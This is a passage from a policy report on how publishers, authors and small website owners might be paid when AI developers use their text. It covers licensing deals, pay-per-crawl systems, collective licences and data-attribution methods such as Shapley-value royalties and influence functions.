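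A publisher that sells retrieval rights should avoid signing away its claims over training unless the developer pays for them. But developers might not pay much more if publishers insisted on selling both, because only the courts can give a newspaper leverage over an archive that developers have already copied. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, sued OpenAI and then settled in return for a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

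Signing a direct deal probably won't bring a publisher's readers back. According to Brookings, publishers with deals at first got many more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the last quarter of 2025, this advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

Large publishers are still signing licensing deals with AI companies. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement. Anthropic relied on fair use for years while its rivals paid for news, but in November 2026 it made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

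### From publisher to author

HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 each, offered each author half, and included a book only if its author agreed. An older book that sells 200 copies a year at a royalty of $1.50 earns its author $900 in three years, so an extra $2,500 would nearly quadruple that income. The price was the same for every book, so the payment would add very little to a bestselling author's income.

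The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argued that half was far too much for the publisher, since the right to license training belongs to the author unless the author has signed it away. HarperCollins could reply that it found the buyer and that few writers of older books would have found one themselves. But agents usually take about 15% for finding a buyer, so doing that work justifies some share for the publisher but probably not half.

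Many writers have less say than HarperCollins's authors. Academics often transfer their copyright to the publisher, which can then license their work without asking them. In 2024 the owner of Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, told investors that Microsoft was paying an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its content. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had told them. Staff reporters depend on their employers to share the money. The French newspaper *Le Monde* agreed to pass a quarter of its income from AI deals on to its journalists, but a newspaper can keep all of this income if neither its contracts nor national law requires it to share.

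Reddit's users get no share of the $203 million. The site had about 73 million daily users at the time, so equal shares would have come to less than $3 each. The radio blogger from the earlier examples would get nothing for posts on Reddit, but would keep the whole fee if any developer offered one for the same posts on a personal site.

### Charging crawlers for each page

Cloudflare carries traffic for more than 20% of websites and can therefore stop a crawler before it reaches a page. In July 2025 it began a private test of a system for charging crawlers, which Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes. A site's owner can let a given crawler in for free, charge it or block it. If the owner decides to charge, the sale works like this:

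1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request with a cryptographic key, which proves which company runs it.
2. Cloudflare sends back the code 402, "Payment Required", and the owner's price, but none of the page's text. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a set of instructions for companies that run crawlers, uses a price of one cent as its example.
3. The crawler either moves on or repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay exactly that price.
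4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. If the crawler has stated the wrong price, it gets an error message and no page.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site's owner.

A crawler can skip a step by including a maximum price in its first request. If the maximum is five cents and the page costs one cent, the crawler gets the page at once and its operator pays one cent. A company that has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare can't pay, so a charge blocks its crawlers, which receive a notice that access is for sale.

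Suppose the radio blog has 200 posts, the blogger charges one cent each time a crawler fetches one, and ten developers agree to pay. If each developer's crawler fetches every post once, the blogger earns $20. But Cloudflare found that more than half of the requests from legitimate crawlers are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit, and a developer that has to pay will try to avoid those requests. If the blogger writes four posts a month and the crawlers fetch only new ones, after that the blogger earns 40 cents a month.

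A charge per crawl also bears little relation to what the owner loses. A visit is worth one to three cents, according to the advertising figures in the Wikipedia study. If a developer pays one cent for a popular page and uses a saved copy in answers that replace 100 visits, the owner loses $1 to $3. The owner could raise the price to $3, but at launch the system allowed only one price for the whole site, and few developers would pay $3 for an obscure page. The price was also the same whether the developer wanted to train on the page or use it to answer one question.

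Cloudflare now accepts that crawling is a poor measure of value, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a move towards payment for use, with Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners. Ceramic.ai pays owners who opt in when their content appears in its search results. You.com lets AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, buy a premium page when they need it. Neither arrangement's prices are public. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a wider test from 30 September, in which AI companies report their use of publishers' content and Cloudflare handles billing and payments.

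Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is a standard for writing machine-readable licence terms. A website's owner adds a short file that states what crawlers may do and what they owe in return. One sample licence in the RSL Collective's specification requires payment through another company each time a crawler fetches a page. Another allows free reuse in return for visible credit and a working link. Crawlers can ignore RSL, as they can robots.txt, so an owner who wants to enforce the terms also needs a service that blocks crawlers.

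Owners have adopted these systems much faster than developers. When the RSL Collective (2025) published the first full version of the standard, it said that more than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies endorsed it, including *The Guardian* and Stack Overflow. Most of the supporters it named were publishers, who hope to be paid. None of the largest developers were partners in Cloudflare's July announcement. Cloudflare's chief executive says in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed. These hints can help it avoid refetching unchanged pages, but they aren't licences to the pages.

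### Marketplaces run by technology companies

In a marketplace, an owner states its terms once and any participating developer can accept them. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes one such marketplace, the Publisher Content Marketplace. Publishers decide what to license and how developers may use it, AI companies choose text to base their answers on, and payment depends on the "delivered value". Publishers also get reports on how AI products have used their work.

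Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, the Associated Press, USA Today and Vox Media were among the publishers that helped design Microsoft's licensing marketplace, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*. Microsoft tested it with Copilot and had begun to add Yahoo as another buyer. Several of these publishers also have direct deals, so at first the marketplace gave another outlet to companies that could already sell their work.

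*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google had been quietly expanding its own licensing scheme and that some critics were sceptical. A month later, Google acknowledged paying news publications for using their content to develop new AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). Because Google is the buyer, the scheme is closer to a direct deal on standard terms than to a market in which buyers compete.

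Payment for value gives a lot of power to whoever measures the value, though it sounds fairer than payment per page. Microsoft runs its marketplace, buys text from it for Copilot and reports how much that text was used. A publisher that suspects the reports understate use needs either a right to inspect the records or another buyer whose reports it can compare with Microsoft's.

Brookings describes a "double bind" in which the largest technology companies' AI products take publishers' readers, and the same companies control the systems through which publishers can be paid. Independent companies such as TollBit and ProRata offer alternatives, but Brookings points out that most depend on venture capital and could be bought by one of the large companies. The danger is real, but it doesn't mean that a publisher should refuse the money, because the experiment on AI Overviews suggested that a publisher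 who stays out is unlikely to get its readers back.

### Collective licences

The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has licensed photocopying since the 1980s, and later added scanning and digital copying. It works through two member organisations. Publishers authorise Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) to include their works, and writers join the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). This authorisation, called a mandate, lets the CLA license all the works together.

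The CLA then sets a tariff, or standard price list. Universities pay by number of students, and businesses by number of employees. The CLA collects information about what its customers copy, deducts its costs and divides the rest between PLS and ALCS, which pay their members. Authors receive their share through ALCS, so they don't have to rely on a publisher to pass it on.

In April 2025, PLS and ALCS agreed that the CLA should develop a generative AI licence for content owners who can't negotiate their own deals (ALPSP, *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence*, 2025). The licence would cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval, and the CLA hoped to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026, PLS began signing up publishers of every size for an online store where AI companies would pay to use their content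 (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026).

Dividing the money is harder for training than for photocopying. A university can record which chapters its lecturers copied, but a developer trains on everything in the collection. Suppose the developer pays £1 million for 100,000 works. Equal shares would give each work £10, whether it was a book or a short article. If the CLA paid by the word, a book of 100,000 words would get 100 times as much as an article of 1,000. Paying by the word seems fairer to book authors, but it would reward padding and give a news report that took months of work less than a long press release.

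Some collective licences cover a much narrower use. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation, added AI rights to its annual licence for companies in mid-2024, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). These rights are for use inside the company. A drug company could have an AI tool summarise journal articles for its scientists, but a developer couldn't use the licence to train a chatbot for the public.

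The Internet Licensing Collective, which grew out of the RSL Collective, is open to websites in general. It launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Its first commercial customer is Yahoo, which uses the licensed text in a search product called Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays one revenue-linked fee for the whole collection, but the collective won't disclose the amount.

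Each publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its work. In an example quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), a publisher might get less when an AI product uses its page to check a fact than when the product displays detailed election results and credits the source. The collective also planned to keep part of the royalties to pay for its work, according to Digiday.

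Joining a collective can also give small owners more leverage. The 1,000 owners of electronics reports in the earlier example could together bargain for up to $20 million. But their threat to withhold the reports works only if they negotiate together. If 100 of them sign cheap separate deals, the developer may no longer need the rest.

Competition law also limits rival publishers' ability to set prices together. ASCAP and BMI, which license music for thousands of American songwriters, have operated under court-supervised antitrust settlements since 1941. If a collective for text grew as large, it could face similar controls, which would protect start-ups from excessive prices but reduce its members' bargaining power.

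### The cost of reaching small owners

Collective licensing reduces the number of contracts needed, which addresses the common objection that developers can't negotiate with everyone whose text they use. If 20 developers each wanted permission from one million owners, they would need 20 million contracts. At $200 of staff time per contract, the paperwork alone would cost $4 billion. With a collective, each owner and each developer signs once, for a total of 1,000,020 contracts, most of which can be online forms.

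The collective still has to find the owners and pay them. Sending a blogger $2 may cost 50 cents, so it makes sense to hold small sums until they add up. Some owners are impossible to find, such as the author of an anonymous forum post from 2009. A voluntary licence leaves these people out, and the developer must either do without their text or use it without permission. Some laws are meant to deal with this by extending a licence to owners who haven't joined.

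The head of the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for large American publishers, told Digiday that its members and AI companies can use the group's template to reach an agreement with fewer meetings.

So far, small owners have had little access to the market. The CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers. In June 2026, Brookings described local newspapers, minority-language outlets and individual creators as effectively absent from AI licensing. The deal with Yahoo, which publishers of any size can join, came five months later, so that description may already be a little too pessimistic.

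Access to a market doesn't guarantee much income, however. The radio blogger could join a collective and still earn only a few dollars a year, because the posts add only a few dollars of value. Refusing to deal with small owners would be unfair in a way that this small payment is not. Low income is more worrying for a local newspaper, whose reports on the town council may be worth a great deal to residents but are rarely useful to a chatbot's other users. Voluntary licences pay for what a text is worth to developers, so they can't account for the residents' interest.

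### Start-ups and researchers

Licensing may also favor rich developers. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year licence for the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would cost about $1 billion. A few companies could afford that, but most start-ups and universities couldn't. Perault, whose employer invests in AI companies, gave this as a reason not to require licences.

Copyright owners reply that start-ups should pay writers as they pay other suppliers, such as chip makers. This is a good answer if developers have a duty to pay for text, because a business that can survive only by evading that duty isn't entitled to an exemption.

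But licences differ from chips in how developers pay for them. A start-up can rent ten chips for a week and rent more as it gains customers, while a fixed-fee licence costs the same however few customers it has. If a newspaper charges $20 million a year for its archive, a developer with 100 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, and a start-up with 100,000 customers pays $200. Per-use fees, or fees linked to revenue like Yahoo's, remove most of this disadvantage. Cloudflare's system might even help start-ups, because they can buy a single page without negotiating with the publisher.

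Established developers also benefit from having collected much of the web before most sites blocked or charged crawlers. Better pricing wouldn't remove this advantage, because a newcomer must still pay for pages that its rivals took for free. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) calls Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers a new phase of "data enclosure", comparing it to the fencing of common land, and treats it as a matter of competition as well as copyright.

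Google has the strongest position. Weiss and colleagues say that it used one crawler for both search and AI, and that it supplied about 88% of the visitors referred to websites. An owner who charged or blocked that crawler risked disappearing from Google's search results, so Google could collect pages for free that its rivals had to pay for. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google had access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. Cloudflare would gain if Google had to pay, but its account of the problem is plausible, and Brookings makes the same complaint. If Google had to use separate crawlers for search and AI, owners could charge it for AI crawling on the same terms as other companies.

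Researchers and archives may suffer more than start-ups, because they have no revenue to share. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free copies of web pages, typically collects more than two billion pages a month. At one cent per page, a month's crawl would cost over $20 million. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) warns that charging crawlers could shut out researchers, educators and cultural heritage institutions, and create new gatekeepers for the web.

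Cloudflare's customers can let such crawlers in for free, but each owner has to choose to do so. The study of refusals in five European countries suggested that most owners never change a default. Cloudflare has also made its defaults stricter. It began blocking training crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025, and a year later it announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block them by default on pages with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

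Exempting non-commercial research from crawler fees by default would solve much of the problem, and most owners would lose little. The exemption would need a condition on reuse, because commercial developers have trained many models on Common Crawl's archives. If nonprofits could collect everything for free and publish it without conditions, no developer would have to pay a crawler fee.

### Crawlers and companies that don't pay

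A developer can also ignore the price. Cloudflare's signatures stop one company's crawler from posing as another's, for example to use a rival's account, but they don't expose an unsigned crawler disguised as an ordinary browser.

Disguising a crawler costs money, because the operator has to rent many internet addresses and send requests slowly enough to look human. At one cent a page, a large company may find it cheaper to pay, particularly if a lawsuit could reveal what it did. A published price can also help the owner in court, because the developer can't easily claim it didn't know the owner wanted payment. Small companies that nobody is watching have less to lose, so crawling fees will probably work best with well-known developers, which also have the most money.

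Payment for each use is harder to enforce than payment for each crawl. Cloudflare can detect a crawler fetching the radio blog's post on capacitors, but it can't detect a chatbot using a saved copy of the post in an answer a week later. Cloudflare relies on the AI company to report that use, and the company pays less if it reports less. For retrieval, contracts can let an independent auditor check the reports against the product's logs.

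## Can revenue be shared according to what each text contributed?

An AI company that promises publishers a share of its revenue needs a rule for dividing it. The company can count observable uses, such as how often its product cites a page or sends a reader there. It can also try to estimate how much each text contributed to the product's answers, which technical papers call data attribution. Counting is easy, and some companies already do it. Estimating contribution sounds fairer and could let the company pay for text that a model learned from in training, which leaves no visits or citations to count. But it is much harder to do, and even harder for anyone outside the company to check.

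### Paying by observed use

Perplexity, whose product answers questions using web pages, announced a pool of money for publishers in August 2025. The money comes from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription that works with the company's web browser. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), publishers get 80% of the subscription revenue and Perplexity keeps 20% for computing costs. Each publisher's share depends on counts of "human visits, search citations, and agent actions" (announcement quoted in Search Engine Journal). An agent action is a task in which Perplexity's assistant uses a page for a user.

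Digiday reported that the initial pool was $42.5 million. At $4 per subscriber per month, about 885,000 people would have to subscribe for a year to generate that much, so Perplexity was offering money that its new product hadn't yet earned. A blog that accounted for one in a million of the counted uses would get $42.50 from the pool.

The 80% share also applies to a cheap subscription, so it brings publishers only $4 per subscriber, as much as a 20% share of Perplexity's $20-a-month Pro plan would. Publishers' income also depends on the company's choice of business model. An earlier Perplexity programme paid them partly from advertising, and the company said in 2025 that the programme would continue. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Perplexity has since dropped advertising, which leaves no advertising revenue to share.

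Observed use measures contribution only roughly. If 50 outlets carry the same news and the product cites one of them, that outlet gets the whole payment for the citation. A page counts as cited whether it supplied the entire answer or only confirmed a date. Publishers can also inflate visits with bots or misleading headlines, as some have long done to earn more from advertising.

Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, took a simpler approach when it set up its Contributor Fund in 2022. It planned to pay photographers in proportion to how much of their work was in the datasets it had supplied to AI developers. Everyone in the dataset would be paid, including people whose pictures never visibly affect an output. But payment would depend on what went into the model rather than how people used it, and a photographer with 1,000 near-identical pictures of a sunset would earn more than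 one with ten rare pictures of a volcano.

### Google's contribution pilot

Google is testing payments based on its own judgement of contribution. In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson describes a pilot for websites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to making AI answers fresh and factual. The pilot covers retrieval, not training. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

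According to Google's help page, quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, a page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is generating the answer. A page that Google only links to afterwards, or only uses to confirm a fact, earns nothing. So a publisher can be listed as a source under an AI Overview and not get paid. This rule avoids rewarding links to pages that contributed little to the answer, but it also means that payment isn't based on links, the one thing a publisher could easily count for itself.

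The payments vary widely. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, another had made $50,000 to $60,000 after a few months, and some smaller sites had made less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

These amounts don't show whether Google measures contribution well. A publisher that earns little can't tell from the monthly figure in its account whether its pages rarely matter or Google pays very little when they do. Davies and Guaglione found no detailed information in the account on how Google calculates the payments. Publishers told reporters that subjects with keen audiences and few competing articles, such as anime and gaming, earn more (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). This may be because Google pays less for pages it could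 easily replace, or because people ask Google more questions about anime.

### The Shapley royalty share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed an explicit formula for texts used in training. It compares the model that a developer sells with models trained on fewer owners' texts:

1. The developer trains a baseline model on text that needs no licence.
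2. For every possible set of owners, it trains another model that also learns from those owners' texts.
3. It takes an answer that its product gave to a user, and works out how likely each of these models was to give exactly the same answer.
4. It uses those probabilities to calculate each owner's share of what the user paid.

The value of a set of owners is the logarithm of the improvement over the baseline:

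Value of a set = log₂ (probability of the answer with the set's texts ÷ probability of the answer from the baseline)

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the probability adds 1 to the value. Suppose owner A's text alone makes the answer 64 times as likely. That is six doublings, so A's text alone has a value of 6. B's text alone makes the answer 4 times as likely, for a value of 2, and both texts together make it 128 times as likely, for a value of 7. The joint value is 7 rather than 8 because the two texts overlap.

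The overlap is what makes the money hard to divide. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deals with it by imagining that the owners join one at a time and averaging over every possible order:

Shapley value of an owner = average, over all orders of joining, of (value with the owner − value just before the owner joins)

A adds 6 when joining first and 7 − 2 = 5 when joining after B, for an average of 5.5. B adds 2 when joining first and 7 − 6 = 1 when joining after A, for an average of 1.5. These averages are the owners' Shapley values. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the total, so A gets 5.5 ÷ 7, or 79%, and B gets 21%. If an owner's text makes the answer less likely on average, the formula sets their share to zero.

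Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties: the payments add up to the total value, owners who contribute the same get the same, an owner who never changes the value gets nothing, and values for separate answers can be added together. These properties are attractive, but the rule takes the measure of value as given, and the measure here is questionable. Wang and colleagues use probability as a stand-in for revenue because nobody knows what a developer would have earned with a different set of texts. But customers don't pay for probability, and if a chatbot tells somebody to fit the wrong capacitor, the site whose mistake it repeated may get the largest royalty.

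### Copies and repeated facts

Now suppose somebody else holds an exact copy of A's text and also signs up for royalties. The model learns nothing new from the copy, so the total value is still 7. The table shows the effect under Shapley's rule and under a simpler rule that pays for each text according to the value that would be lost if that text were removed. The percentages assume the developer divides the whole pool in proportion to the values.

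| Rule | A | Holder of the copy | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, no copy | 5.5 (79%) | – | 1.5 (21%) |
| Shapley, with a copy | 2.83 (40%) | 2.83 (40%) | 1.33 (19%) |
| Removal, no copy | 5 (83%) | – | 1 (17%) |
| Removal, with a copy | 0 | 0 | 1 (100%) |

Under the removal rule, A and the copier both get nothing, because the developer could drop either text and still have the other. Yet it would lose most of the value if it dropped both. Wang and colleagues reject the rule for this reason, and because removing almost any single source from a very large dataset changes almost nothing. B could also exploit the rule by posting A's text on a free website, so that A would get nothing and B would get the whole pool.

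Shapley's rule avoids that result, but A still loses almost half of the royalty to somebody who contributed nothing. The two copies together get 81%, slightly more than A got alone, because B is now less likely to join before both of them. An owner can therefore gain a little by registering the same text under several names. Ten copies would bring A 84%, and no number of copies could bring more than 86%. If B instead registers a copy of A's text under a second name, B's two accounts together collect 60%, up from 21%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious owners could manipulate the shares by copying, and leave a solution to future research.

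A developer could look for exact copies of a text and pay only for the earliest. Paraphrases are harder to deal with, and a language model can produce thousands of them cheaply. Facts are harder still, because people may legitimately repeat them. Suppose a newspaper spends months proving that a minister took a bribe, and 49 other outlets report the story the next day. Neither Shapley's rule nor the removal rule takes account of who did the work, so if any of the 50 articles would have taught the model the fact equally well, each outlet gets 2% of the royalty for it under Shapley's rule and nothing under the removal rule.

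The developer could instead pay each text's owner only for what the text added to those published before it. The newspaper would then get the whole royalty for the fact. But an outlet that checked the story independently a week later would get nothing, although its confirmation is useful to readers. The rule would also favour whoever rushed to publish a rumour first.

### What the experiments show

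Wang and colleagues tested the formula on pictures and on text. For text, they trained a small language model with 410 million parameters on general web pages. They treated five collections as if each had one owner: PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central (both medical), Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub, and European Parliament proceedings. They then trained the model further on different combinations of the five.

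For a medical abstract about how the spine moves during walking, PubMed Abstracts had the highest Shapley value, PubMed Central also scored high, and Wikipedia made a small positive contribution. The parliamentary proceedings, mostly in foreign languages, had a negative value. For a set of simple algebra problems, only Wikipedia stood out, probably because it has many articles on mathematics. In the picture experiments, the artist whose style was closest to the picture's received the largest share.

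These results are sensible but preliminary. The method could tell medical writing from parliamentary debates, which is much easier than telling one radio blog from another. The passages also came from existing collections, so the experiment didn't measure contributions to answers that users had asked for. Nobody had an independent measure of the right shares, so the researchers could only check that the ranking matched their expectations.

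One of the picture results looks worse than the paper suggests. When the researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which no participating owner had supplied, the four participating brands got nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues regard this as expected, but the formula always shares out 100% of the money, so four owners who had contributed almost nothing would each have collected about a quarter of it. The developer could fix this by making the total payment depend on how much the owners' contributions improved on the baseline, instead of dividing a fixed sum.

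The royalty shares also don't determine how much revenue the developer should keep. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another participant, without whom the texts produce no value. In the example with A and B, the developer then gets 52%, A gets 38% and B gets 10%. When somebody adds the copy of A's text, the developer's share rises to 65%, because the developer is still indispensable and A no longer is. Training datasets contain many overlapping texts, so this calculation might give a developer with a million sources nearly all the revenue.

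### Lichtman's criticism

US regulators have already used Shapley values to divide copyright money. The Copyright Royalty Board sets the price of some licences that owners have to grant, including one that lets streaming services use a song's words and notes. In 2015 it praised the Shapley value while dividing about $1 million of cable television royalties between two claimants, and it relied on Shapley calculations when setting music streaming rates in 2019 and 2023. The legal scholar Lichtman, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that the method is unsuited to this purpose.

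Lichtman first argues, as several economists had told the board, that Shapley values don't predict what a market would pay. One of the economists gave the example of three glove sellers, two with a right-hand glove each and one with a left-hand glove. A pair is worth $1. The seller of the left glove gets a Shapley value of 67 cents, and the other two get 17 cents each. In a real market, only one right glove would sell, so the two sellers would undercut each other until the price of a right glove was close to nothing. Likewise, a developer that could bargain separately with the owners of the two copies of A's text would pay each of them very little.

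The values also depend heavily on who counts as a participant. If a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker are all needed to do up a flat, and the work adds $120 to its value, each gets $40. If an estate agent is needed too, each gets $30. If the job needs three painters instead of one, everybody gets $20, and the painters as a group get $60. Lichtman adds that if any one of the three painters could do the job alone, each painter would get $10 and everybody else $30. The formula actually gives the painters $2 each and the others $38, which strengthens the point. A publisher's royalty might similarly depend on whether the developer counted it as one owner, as 20 magazines or as 500 writers.

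The last objection is that Shapley's formula divides the value of what already exists without accounting for how people will respond to the division. This matters because copyright exists to encourage people to create things.

The best reply is that dividing a pool differs from setting a price. Lichtman accepts Shapley's method for friends sharing a taxi, since the fare is fixed, everyone knows who is in the car, and they only want to split the fare fairly. A royalty pool can be similar. The developer and the owners can negotiate the total first, and a contract can list who takes part and what counts as one owner. Then nobody has to claim that the shares are market prices. If owners deserve a fair share of a joint product, a rule that gives a replaceable text some credit may be better than a market that gives it none.

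This reply answers the objection about markets fairly well, but not the one about participants. Unlike friends sharing a taxi, owners with money at stake might register under several names to increase their share. A contract can prohibit splitting and copying, but somebody has to enforce it. The reply also leaves open whether the shares would encourage useful writing, which depends on what creators do when they learn how the money is divided.

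### Cheaper estimates of training contributions

No developer could apply the full formula to a commercial model, because it requires a separate model for every combination of owners. Five owners would require 32 models, and 20 would require more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect their method to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough material to affect the model noticeably. They say that very small sources would get tiny shares, which might also be noisy because training is partly random. Retraining the model might change the radio blogger's royalty more than doubling the quality of the posts would.

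The best-known shortcut is the influence function, which estimates how an answer's probability would change if one text had counted slightly more in training. A computer works out the direction in which the text pushed the model's weights and the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two largely agree, the text probably helped:

Influence of a text on an answer ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(text)

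Each g is a gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the text or answer. H⁻¹ corrects for interactions between changes in different weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Calculating a gradient for every training passage would have taken about as much computation as training the model again, so they narrowed the search, partly by looking for passages that shared words with the question. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages. A royalty system would therefore have to make many tiny payments, each with its own error.

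Developers can save some of the cost by storing a compressed gradient for each passage. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 billion passages of 1,000 tokens. At 100 kilobytes each, the compressed gradients would take up a petabyte, which a large developer can afford. But compression adds error. Influence functions also approximate the effect of removing one text at a time, so they tend to give too little credit to a text that has copies elsewhere in the dataset.

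Wang also worked on In-Run Data Shapley, a method that avoids retraining by estimating contributions while the model trains. It takes far less computation than the full formula. However, the developer has to set it up before training starts, so it can't be used to determine what anybody is owed for a model that already exists. The developer also has to choose the sample texts used to measure contributions before knowing what users will ask.

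Similarity search takes even less computation. It looks for training texts that resemble the answer, in their exact words or in a numerical representation of their meaning. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) can find word-for-word matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of its training text within seconds. But a match doesn't show that the model learned the words from that page. A model may have learned about capacitors from a textbook and happen to phrase its answer like the radio blog. Payments based on similarity search would then go to the blogger instead of the textbook's publisher.

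In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared keyword search with their own gradient-based method for finding passages that had influenced a model with 8 billion parameters, searching a dataset of 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that changed the model's predictions. Developers therefore have to decide whether to pay for pages that state the answer or pages that affected the model, since these may be different pages.

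*DATE-LM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of attribution methods on language models. None was best at every task, and simpler methods sometimes did about as well as sophisticated ones. An owner's royalties could therefore vary considerably with the method the developer picked, and the developer would have no clear scientific reason to prefer one.

Developers could also save money by measuring only a sample of answers and scaling up the results, as Wang and colleagues suggest. This works for big owners. But suppose the radio blog affects one in 10 million answers, and a developer samples 100,000 of the billion answers its product gives each month. Each month's sample would have only a 1% chance of including an answer the blog affected. The blogger would get the right amount on average, but would be paid only about once every eight years.

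### Contributions from retrieved pages

A page's contribution is much easier to estimate when a product fetches the page to answer a question. The developer can leave the page out of the prompt and run the model again, without retraining it. For ten pages, the full Shapley calculation needs at most 1,024 runs, including one with no pages. That is too expensive to do for every question but possible for a sample.

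*Document Valuation in LLM Summaries* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) tests a method that takes much less computation, using summaries of Amazon product reviews. The method groups similar reviews and calculates Shapley values for the groups instead of the individual reviews. Ten pages that fall into four groups, for example, would need only 16 runs. The results stayed close to those of the full calculation.

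Grouping also protects other owners when someone copies a text. If the developer treats A's text and its copy as one group, the group gets 5.5 and B keeps 1.5, as if the copy didn't exist. But A, who wrote the original, still has to split the 5.5 with the copier.

Product reviews are a simpler case than the web, where pages disagree and publishers have money at stake. Newer assistants also search many times before they answer. If an assistant reads a page, learns the name of a part from it and then searches for that part, removing the first page changes everything that follows. To find out what that page contributed, the developer would have to rerun the whole search, not just the last step.

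### Who could check the payments?

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes guidance from the advertising technology group Prebid. It points out that publishers can check charges for crawling against their own records, but an AI company that shares revenue divides it by its own measure of contribution. Publishers can count the visits that Perplexity sends them, but they can't count its citations, which appear on other people's screens. They can estimate how often Perplexity cites them by asking it a few thousand typical questions.

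Contributions to training are much harder to check from outside. An auditor would need the model's weights, the training dataset and a sample of the answers given to users, all of which developers guard closely. Publishers are unlikely to get access to them, but an independent firm bound to secrecy might. It could confirm that an owner's texts were in the dataset and repeat the developer's calculation of contributions on answers that it chose. It could also train a few small models with and without a large owner's texts and check whether the developer's method predicts the difference.

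Owners can also cheaply test a developer's method for measuring contributions. Mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist to catch people who copied their maps. The radio blogger could similarly invent a nickname for a common fault. If a chatbot later uses the nickname but the developer reports no contribution from the blog, the developer's method has missed something. This test can expose a bad method, but it can't show how much the blogger should have been paid.

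The choice of baseline would need particular attention, because under the formula from Wang and colleagues, owners earn money only for what they add to text that needs no licence. If a developer had another model paraphrase A's articles and put the paraphrases in the baseline as its own material, A's articles would add almost nothing and A would earn almost nothing, even if the developer did the rest of the calculation carefully. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because developers now train on a good deal of text written by other models. An auditor would therefore have to trace where the baseline text came from as well as check the arithmetic.

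## What do credit and disclosure rules do for content owners?

Owners rarely get the access they need to check how much a text contributed to a model, so governments and developers might settle for credit and disclosure, which are simpler. Credit means showing readers whose work an AI answer draws on, usually through a link. Disclosure means telling owners and regulators what a developer trained its model on. Neither policy pays anyone directly, but owners hope that credit will bring them readers or a reputation, and that disclosure will show them whom to charge.

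### Why a model often can't name its source

A retrieval product can cite a page because it keeps a record of fetching it. A model that answers from its parameters has no such record, because the training program didn't log which text caused which change to the weights. If a user asks for a source, the model predicts a plausible one, just as it predicts any other text. It usually gets famous sources right, because thousands of pages name Shakespeare next to his lines, but it may invent a title or an address for an obscure blog. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) points out that people who want to avoid plagiarism currently can't, because they don't know when a model is drawing on somebody's work.

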